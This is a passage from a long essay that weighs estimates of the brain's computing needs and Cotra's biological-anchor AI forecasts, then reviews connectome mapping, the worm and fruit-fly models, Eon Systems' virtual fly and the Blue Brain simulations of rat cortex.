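There are several reasons to think this estimate is too high. Most neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, and few resemble large pyramidal cells. Applying the ten-billion figure only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.6 × 10²⁰, and many of those neurons are also smaller than large pyramidal cells. A deep network may also be an inefficient way to imitate a neuron. The experiment shows that this kind of network needs several layers, but another kind of model might need far fewer operations.

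The inputs matter as well. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues tested how well simpler models could reproduce a detailed model of a different cortical neuron, using inputs like those in a living brain. A model that added up the inputs and applied a single nonlinear step predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy. But both teams were imitating computer models, and nobody knows how closely such models match real neurons.

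It is also unclear how accurate the imitation has to be. In a large simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing a single spike reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Noise constantly shifts spikes in real brains without disrupting thought, so thinking probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of every spike. But some circuits, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds, do need very precise timing.

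High average accuracy doesn't show that a model is good enough either. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus gave him the example of a vision model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Such a model could score well on a test and still be useless for an animal's survival.

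### Glia, chemical signals and learning

Brains also contain about as many other cells as neurons. Many of these are glia, which support neurons and can influence their signals. Some chemicals also spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Carlsmith accepts that these processes may be important for thinking, but he doubts that they add much to the computing power needed, because they tend to be slower than spikes, less precisely targeted or less common.

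The speed of a process greatly affects how much computing power it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 85 billion non-neuronal cells needed 100 FLOP, ten times a second. The total would be 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the central estimate. A process can therefore be essential to the brain and still take little computing power to simulate.

Learning is a more serious uncertainty, because it can change any synapse. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses needed 10 FLOP once a second to update its strength, learning would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Updating every millisecond would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Many learning processes are slow, which favours the lower figure, but neuroscientists haven't established how complicated the update rules are.

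Cells may also compute or store information in networks of proteins. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain could in theory rely on complex chemical computations of this kind. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins rather than neurons as the brain's processors and estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ calculations a second.

The usual reply, that a cell's chemistry matters only through the signals the cell sends, is true, but this saves computing power only if a fairly simple rule connects the cell's incoming signals to its outgoing ones. If the outgoing signals depend on thousands of interacting proteins in a way that no simple rule captures, the model has to include the proteins. Whether such a rule exists is the same question as whether the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap requires, and estimating FLOP/s can't settle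 it.

### How the estimates compare with machines of 2026

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 22,680 nodes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives each node's peak speed as about 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, for a combined peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

| Estimate of the brain's needs | FLOP/s | LineShine's peak as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 2,700 |
| Top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 27 |
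| Top of the range from mouse neurons | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 8 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 10²¹ | 0.003 |

Real programs run well below peak speed. When Feng and colleagues ran a brain model on most of the machine, the model sustained about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, limited mainly by memory and communication. But even 1% of LineShine's peak would be 27 times the central estimate.

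Ten V100 chips, which cost about $100,000 in 2020, could already match the central estimate, with a combined peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A single chip reached Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. Moravec had argued that computing power set the pace of progress in AI. If his estimate was right, anyone with $10,000 could have bought as much computing power as the brain needs in 2020, yet no one had a human-level program to run on it.

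### Running the right program and finding it

All these estimates cover the computing power needed to run a program that already works. They don't include the computing power needed to find that program. Similarly, anyone who already knows the right setting for the lock with 100 switches can open it in seconds, but finding that setting is hard.

In machine learning, computers do much of the work of finding a suitable program, and that work also takes FLOP. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, played 4.9 million games in training. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore be far too slow to create one in a reasonable time. Extra computing power also won't help if the training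 method or the data are unsuitable.

The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides copying a brain into scanning that particular brain and working out the rules by which neurons compute and change, and notes that either is useless without the other. It estimates that specifying 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each would take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly two petabytes. A modern data centre could easily store that much data, but someone would have to measure it first, and that can't be done just by using a faster computer.

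Fitting a model to measurements also takes computing power, but Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for this because the amount varies so much with the model, the data and the method. The FLOP/s estimates therefore support the third of the four claims that people conflate, that the hardware is large enough, but they are very little evidence for the other three.

### From brain estimates to a date

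Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the computing power needed to find the program. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), she estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Human-level AI would probably qualify, though the two aren't quite the same.

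Her method has three main steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP/s the finished system would need. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's, because she thought early AI systems would be less efficient than brains.
2. Estimate the training compute, the total FLOP needed to produce such a system.
3. Project how fast computing gets cheaper, training methods improve and budgets grow, and find the year in which someone could pay for the training.

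The second step is by far the most uncertain. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The low-end anchor is the computation a human brain performs through childhood and youth. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The high-end anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution. Cotra guessed that those alive at a typical moment performed a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and multiplied this by about 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to figures in between, based mainly on how much data a neural network of brain-like size might need. Her median date was about 2050.

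LineShine at full speed would take about four days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about a million billion years to perform 10⁴¹. Dates based on these anchors therefore depend heavily on which one a forecaster trusts.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing power a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because AI will use it differently from brains. In his view, the requirement depends on the algorithm, and nobody yet knew the right one. He saw Moravec's forecast of human-level machines by about 2010 as an earlier failure of estimates based on the brain.

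Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the estimates are more useful as rough bounds than as a prediction. Evolution produced human intelligence, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is plausibly enough, and a better algorithm could only bring the date forward. This is a fair defence of the upper bound, but that bound is too high to rule out much. Yudkowsky's objection weakens the median much more, since the median depends on guesses about how an unknown system would learn.

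Events since 2020 have supported parts of both views. Reaching the lifetime anchor was clearly not enough to produce human-level ability. Some language models of 2022 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train without becoming human-level, and by 2025 the largest had taken more than 10²⁶, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

Training methods also improved faster than Cotra expected. She had assumed that the computing power needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, the midpoint of Cotra's range would cut the requirement about fivefold, while the rate Ho's team estimated would cut it about 500-fold. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the requirement depends on the algorithm, but correcting this one assumption in Cotra's framework also gives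 an earlier date.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which would require much less computing power, and progress in some areas had been faster than she expected. The change had little to do with her estimate of what the brain computes.

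## Wiring diagrams, and working models of the worm and the fly

Copying a brain would avoid the search for a program, because the brain already contains one that works, but that program is hard to extract. Neuroscientists have made the most progress in mapping the wiring, and they now have complete connectomes of a worm and a fruit fly. Their attempts to turn those maps into working models are the best evidence so far on how much of a brain's program can be learned from its wiring.

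### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping a connectome destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Preserve the dead brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. Cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.
3. Image every section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.
4. Align the images by computer and trace each neuron from one section to the next.
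5. Have people proofread the result, because the software sometimes joins two neurons into one or loses a branch.

For the fruit fly connectome, Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Larger animals are still at an early stage:

| Animal | What researchers have mapped down to synapses |
|---|---|
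| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten connectomes, from different individuals |
| Adult fruit fly | A whole female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord, both proofread |
| Larval zebrafish | Several whole brains imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, with 16,000 neurons |

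The human sample is less complete than the table suggests. By Zanichelli and colleagues' count, people had fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

An electron microscope shows where a neuron goes and what it touches, but reveals little about its molecules. Those molecules determine which chemical messenger a synapse uses, how strongly the receiving cell responds, and how easily that cell fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves labels that mark particular proteins. Researchers can also make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Software can then match two fragments of the same neuron even if the software has lost track of the branch between them. Nobody has yet mapped a whole brain this way.

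### What a human connectome would take

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. They extend the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030 and give $100 billion, or $1.16 per neuron, as the budget threshold for a human connectome.

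Extrapolating from the trend is less reliable than it looks. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, or 1.25 million per cubic millimetre, while the human sample has only 16,000 per cubic millimetre. The microscope therefore has to image almost 80 times as much tissue for each human cortical neuron as for each fish neuron. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more branched, so they need more proofreading.

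Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. That is about a million times the two petabytes that the finished list of synapses might need. Recent compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave around 20 exabytes (20 million terabytes). If one electron microscope could image four cubic millimetres a year, imaging a human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 30,000 microscopes a decade.

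These quantities are far too large for a university laboratory, but extra money would help, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's test. Preserved tissue can be stored, so funders can add microscopes and the work can take as long as it needs. Software has also made proofreading much cheaper, and it now costs about as much as imaging. Mapping a human brain may never be worth the price, but it doesn't seem to require any new scientific principle.

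### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm shows that a wiring diagram can do little by itself. John White and his colleagues spent about 15 years on the worm's connectome, which they published in 1986. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly from one cell to another.

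It was also a composite of five worms. Later maps of individuals showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Such worms still crawl and feed in much the same way, so many individual synapses probably don't matter much, but the map doesn't show which ones do.

The wiring diagram also doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs. Biologists think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes, and many of the others seem to signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly. A point neuron that fires at a threshold is therefore the wrong model for many of the worm's neurons. Recording from living worms would help, but the neurons are hard to follow because the worm bends as it moves. In one of the largest sets of recordings, from 2023, Atanas and colleagues measured about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 moving worms.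 Each recording lasted 16 minutes, with fewer than two measurements a second.

OpenWorm, a project open to volunteers, set out around 2011 to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. Its members had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they used values from related channels in other animals for the rest. In the version the project described in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm could not sense the results of its own movements. It could crawl but not follow a smell or learn.

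BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates the feedback between the worm's brain, body and surroundings. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, connected to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The virtual worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. Removing the synapses or the gap junctions disrupts the neurons' coordinated activity, and the worm then moves forward badly.

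This is real progress, but the model is based on less data about the worm than its behaviour suggests. Zhao's team checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against measurements and gave the others values based on neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance comes partly from this fitting. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's 302 neurons, well below the share Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation.

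### When signals don't follow the wires

An experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023), described by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that missing measurements are only part of the problem, because the map itself leaves out some of the signalling between neurons. Randi's team used worms whose neurons respond to light and also glow when active. They switched on one neuron at a time and watched the others, measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

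One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Many of these are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and the worm has more than 300 kinds. Randi's team found that many rapid effects of one neuron on another depended on the kind of packet in which neurons store neuropeptides, so modellers probably can't treat them as just a slow background influence. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes neuropeptides.

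The experiment is evidence against reading a brain's function directly from its connectome, but not against copying a worm, because the measurements supply some of what the wiring lacks. The worm has 302 neurons, so researchers can hope to switch on every one and record what happens. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this thoroughly enough to work out how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

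Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to do without the wiring altogether. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The best networks' predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that continues, predicting 180 time steps (about two minutes) ahead instead of 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, a large but not impossible number. Even then, the result would be a simulation of the worm's neural activity, not an emulation.

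### A fly brain made of identical point neurons

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and yet a cruder model of it has done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's connectome into a network of 127,400 point neurons. Each has a voltage v, which leaks back to its resting value, and an input g, which fades:

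dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron spikes, the g of each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them if the spiking neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Software had predicted each neuron's type from the microscope images. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45. The modellers were free to adjust only the 0.275 figure, since the others came from earlier studies of flies.

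According to these equations, if spikes reach n excitatory synapses of a resting neuron at once, its voltage peaks about nine milliseconds later at 0.043 × n millivolts above rest. The neuron fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts, which takes about 160 synapses. Connections with fewer synapses can make it fire only if several inputs arrive close together.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mostly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they also shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. So the response depended on the fly's particular wiring, not on some general property of large networks.

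The model also made new predictions. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to food. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, and the flies behaved as predicted.

The model was also tested on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings confirmed this. Judging by direct connections alone, both groups should activate it, but in the model the second group also excites neurons that inhibit it.

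### How accurate the fly model is

When the start-up Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, it said this model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy (part of the announcement appears on Human Progress). In their paper, Shiu and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 91% for the 164 predictions they could check.

The 95% probably comes from one part of the paper, a screen of 106 types of neuron. The team activated each type in the model and in living flies, and noted whether the fly extended its proboscis:

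| | The fly extended it | The fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| The model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 of the 106 types made the fly extend its proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Without the screen, its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%, which is probably the fairest single figure.

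The model's mistakes show which missing details matter. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time, and a cell can switch on a behaviour by silencing another cell that was holding it back. The model can't reproduce this, which may be why it missed Phantom, a neuron that seems to work this way. It also misjudged a neuron called Usnea. When the team disrupted Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as they did when the whole neuron was silenced, so Usnea probably relies on the kind of signal that Randi's team found in worms.

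Shiu and colleagues also left out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, and internal states such as hunger, and their model can't learn. They picked two well-studied circuits that run from a known sense to a known movement. Even strong stimulation of the sugar neurons activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, well under 1%. The model is therefore good evidence that wiring and a simple rule can explain some fast, reflex-like behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the fly's brain.

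Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) made up for missing measurements in a different way. They built a network of 64 cell types, using the connectome of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion to decide which cells connect. Many other parameters were unknown. Shiu and colleagues put the number of free parameters in a model of this kind at 734. Lappalainen's team set the unknown parameters by training the network to detect motion, as one would train an AI, and the simulated cells then behaved much like those in real flies.

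This result is encouraging because knowing what a circuit is for took the place of measuring its cells one by one. But the approach loses part of the appeal of copying, because training a model of a circuit requires knowing its task, and nobody could specify the task for most of the human cortex.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a fly walking around a virtual sandpit, grooming itself and eating slices of banana. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts that the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to The Verge, he also called it "a real uploaded animal", but the experts it consulted were not convinced.

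The company's own technical account is much more careful. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined published models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. One member of the team was Philip Shiu, whose 2024 model served as the brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The parts came from very different places:

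| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| How the brain responds to taste and dust | The connectome, in Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Which neurons control turning, speed, grooming and eating | Experiments on real flies |
| How strongly those neurons change the movement | Values that the team chose by hand |
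| How the legs move in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| The body and its physics | A published model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan |

So the connectome helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, and the demonstration reads only a handful. Eon's engineers compare this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but the part corresponding to the engine isn't copied from the fly. In their post, they call the visual activity "decorative" and say the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's behaviour.

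The most detailed criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking controllers can hide almost any fault in the brain model. Even random signals could look like fly behaviour once the controllers had turned them into steps. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

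Eon could find out how much the connectome contributes simply by shuffling the brain model's connections with the body attached, as Shiu and colleagues had already done with the brain model alone. If the shuffled fly still found the banana, the controllers and hand-picked settings would explain its success. The company's post reports no such test. Even if the fly did much better with the real wiring, the demonstration would mostly confirm what the 2024 paper had shown about feeding and grooming.

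Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. This looks very optimistic, because the wiring diagram alone would require mapping about 500 times as much tissue as the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped.

Since then, the male fly's connectome, which covers about 166,700 neurons, has attracted similar attention. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, describes how programmers connected it to video games and Bitcoin trading. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it can play *Doom*. Because flies did not evolve to play video games, a programmer has to decide which neurons receive the picture and which press the buttons. More importantly for emulation, the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's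 equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers could use it to replace some of the trained walking controllers with the fly's own circuits.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Researchers might not understand how a system works even if they had a perfect wiring diagram and could record from every part. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) on the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran some early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the conclusions they reached using neuroscience methods.

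They used a simulation of the chip and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. First they disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need and the others did not, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Using other methods, they found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though their function had nothing to do with brightness. The methods found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

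The comparison between brains and chips is limited because brains tolerate the loss of many cells, while a chip can fail if it loses one transistor. Evolution may also have given brain regions more distinct jobs than designers give general-purpose transistors. Neuroscientists have learned true things by these methods, including which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis. But the study is a good reason not to assume that more data will produce understanding by itself.

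The same experiment is much more encouraging for copying a brain. Enthusiasts had photographed a real chip, traced its wires and worked out a connectome of its transistors. The simulation built from this ran the games perfectly well, and nobody had to discover from recordings how it did so. Sandberg and Bostrom hope the same approach will work for brains. It worked for the chip because every transistor follows the same simple rule, which engineers already knew. Neuroscientists are starting to get the wiring of neurons, but they don't yet know the rules neurons follow.

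### Whether function can be read from structure

Finding those rules is the structure-to-function problem, and how much of it is engineering depends on the size of the animal. In a worm, a fly or a young fish, researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring what neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars per project. They wrote this partly to attract funding, so it is sensible to discount their forecast somewhat. But they also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. There has been no concerted effort in the forty years since the first worm connectome, so the lack of a full emulation is weaker evidence of a deep scientific obstacle than it first appears.

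The type of measurement matters as well as the amount. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may be causing B to fire, or a third neuron may be driving both with different delays. A longer recording of the same behaviour may never tell these possibilities apart, but silencing A and watching B will. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch neurons on and off, in addition to more hours of observation.

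In mammals, researchers can't solve this problem by recording neurons directly. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and they are too slow to catch every spike. Light scatters in thick tissue, electrodes damage it, and the animal has to stay alive throughout, whereas researchers can image a preserved brain for years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of structure to stay ahead of recordings, so anyone copying a human brain would have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules.

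Nobody knows whether that inference can be accurate enough. The fly model suggests that a very rough rule is enough for some circuits, while Randi's results suggest that for others the wiring is misleading without chemical detail. Shiu and colleagues cite work on a small cluster of neurons in crustaceans, which found that a wiring diagram narrows down how a circuit might work but doesn't fully determine it. Labels for receptors and ion channels might narrow it down much further. Collecting those labels across a whole brain is an engineering problem, but learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from them is still research. A larger budget can speed up that research but can't guarantee an answer.

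A single larval zebrafish may soon provide a good test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons, probably 70 to 80% of the total, roughly once a second for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Others have already trained networks to predict this activity without wiring data, and the predictions become less accurate further into the future. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of the same fish within about a year. Modellers could then measure how much the predictions improve when they know which neurons connect. A large improvement would make it more plausible that structure can substitute for recordings in bigger brains. Little or no improvement might be due to the slow recordings, so researchers would have to repeat the test with faster ones and with molecular labels before concluding that the wiring contains too little information.

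## The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram thought modellers could simulate mammalian cortex without waiting for a complete connectome. They would measure a sample of the neurons in a piece of cortex, find the rules by which such neurons connect, and have a computer fill in the rest. He expected that if the parts were accurate enough, the tissue's behaviour would follow without anyone designing it. His two projects, the Swiss Blue Brain Project and the European Human Brain Project, are the largest attempts so far to simulate a mammalian brain from biological detail.

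The Swiss Blue Brain project began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, according to New Atlas' *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years* (2009). On 22 July 2009, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), and he promised that if the project succeeded, it would send the conference a hologram to talk to. He wanted the simulation to be detailed enough to include genes turning on and off. ArtsJournal's *Ten Years Ago A Neuroscientist Said He Could Build A Human Brain* reports that many neuroscientists found this strategy absurdly implausible.

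The ten years passed without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain was far from that goal in 2009, when its model had about 10,000 neurons and, according to New Atlas, needed roughly a laptop's worth of computing power for each. At that rate, simulating a human brain would take the computing power of about 86 billion laptops.

### Building cortex from a sample

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, describe what Blue Brain had achieved after a decade. Their model covers 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in a region that processes touch from the hind limb. It has about 31,000 biophysical neurons, and they built it in six steps:

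1. Sample the cells. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex, sorted the 2,052 best-stained ones by shape, and traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 shapes and 11 firing patterns, which combine into 207 types.
2. Fill the volume. Software made slightly varied copies of the traced neurons and placed them in the cortex's layers, at densities measured in rats.
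3. Infer the connections. Software found 638 million points where one neuron's axon passed close to another's dendrite. It then deleted most of them, until the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axon matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained, or one in 17.
4. Make the neurons fire. An algorithm adjusted the density of up to 13 types of ion channel until each model neuron's spikes had the right height, width and frequency. The team tested the results with different stimuli and rejected about 60% of them.
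5. Set the synapses. The model has 1,941 types of connection, and for the vast majority nobody had measured the strength. The team gave these the average for a broader class, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons.
6. Run the model and compare its activity with recordings that had played no part in building it.

Most of the model is therefore inferred. Markram and colleagues tested the inferred strengths on ten types of connection they had held back, and found a correlation of 0.6 with the measured responses. The inferred values account for about a third of the variation (0.6 squared), so the values for individual pathways could be quite wrong.

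Markram answers that biological measurements constrain one another, so a model can be roughly right with far fewer of them than one might expect. The project found two errors that illustrate this. Earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again and found about 109,000. Published strengths for excitatory synapses were also about three times too low to produce the voltage changes that experimenters had recorded. A laboratory that studied only cell density or only synapses could easily have missed both errors.

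### What the rat model reproduced

The model's most impressive result was that it predicted how calcium changes the way neurons fire together. The calcium in the fluid around neurons affects how reliably their synapses work, and experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much of it as a living brain has. At that higher level, the model's neurons fired together in slow bursts, about once a second. At a lower level, they fired irregularly. The team then varied the calcium around real slices and saw the same change.

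They also imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 fibres from the thalamus, the structure that passes signals from the senses to the cortex. Most of the model's responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally responded first, as in recordings from anaesthetised rats. Fewer neurons reduced their firing in the model than in the animals. In another test, many neurons could distinguish two inputs that arrived 0.15 millimetres apart.

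Markram and colleagues say that the model reproduced such experiments "without parameter tuning". They had tuned the neurons and synapses to data about each, but had not adjusted them afterwards to improve the behaviour of the whole network, which makes the matches more convincing. But the team still chose the calcium level and how strongly to stimulate the cells, and the model resembled living brains only near the point where the bursts begin. Several of those tests used a calcium concentration of 1.25 millimoles per litre, while reported values for living animals are mostly 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as the animal falls asleep.

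The data also came from different animals and parts of the cortex. The neuron shapes came from the hind-limb area of young rats, but the wiring from the thalamus came from the whisker area. Many of the recordings used for comparison came from adults, other parts of the cortex or other species. Markram and colleagues take the model's agreement with these recordings as a sign that it captures something general about cortex. It could also mean that the tests were too coarse to detect the differences between a young rat's hind-limb area and an adult's whisker area.

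The model leaves out gap junctions, glia, and the chemicals that modulate whole groups of neurons. It also leaves out any lasting change at synapses, so it cannot learn. All the tests concern patterns of spikes, and none shows that the model can do anything a rat does.

### A model 140 times larger

Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, extended the method to most of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. When they first ran the model, the neurons stayed silent because it lacked the synapses that come from other brain regions, which make up about two-thirds of the total in a real brain.

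To replace the missing input, the team injected random current into each neuron's cell body. Injecting the same amount everywhere left some groups of neurons silent and others far too active, or made the whole network fire in bursts. So the team divided the neurons into nine groups by layer and type, and adjusted the input to each group until its firing rate was a chosen fraction of the rate recorded in animals. To fit the network's activity, they adjusted only these nine settings and a tenth for how noisy the input was. The groups that needed the most current were those estimated to lack the most synapses, which suggests that the current was replacing input those synapses would have provided.

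With these settings, the model's responses to a whisker touch matched those of living rodents to within milliseconds, at calcium levels closer to the living brain's than in 2015. The team recreated five published experiments in all, including two they had used to set up the model. The matches were closest when background activity was only 10 to 50% of the recorded rates. This supports the view that electrodes disproportionately record the busiest cells, and so also supports the low spike rates in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing needs.

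The simulation uses random current in place of input from outside the modelled region. In a living rat, much of that input would carry information about what the animal sees, remembers or is about to do. Random current can keep neurons near their normal level of activity, but it carries none of this information. Modelling more of the brain would reduce the problem, but it would require the same kinds of data for every added region.

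Isbister and colleagues again borrowed data to fill gaps, using measurements from mice for rats, from adults for young animals, and from two areas of touch cortex for all eight in the model. They point out that all 19 data-driven models of rodent cortical circuits in a recent review mix sources in similar ways. That is a fair answer to the charge that Blue Brain was unusually careless, but the borrowed numbers may still be wrong.

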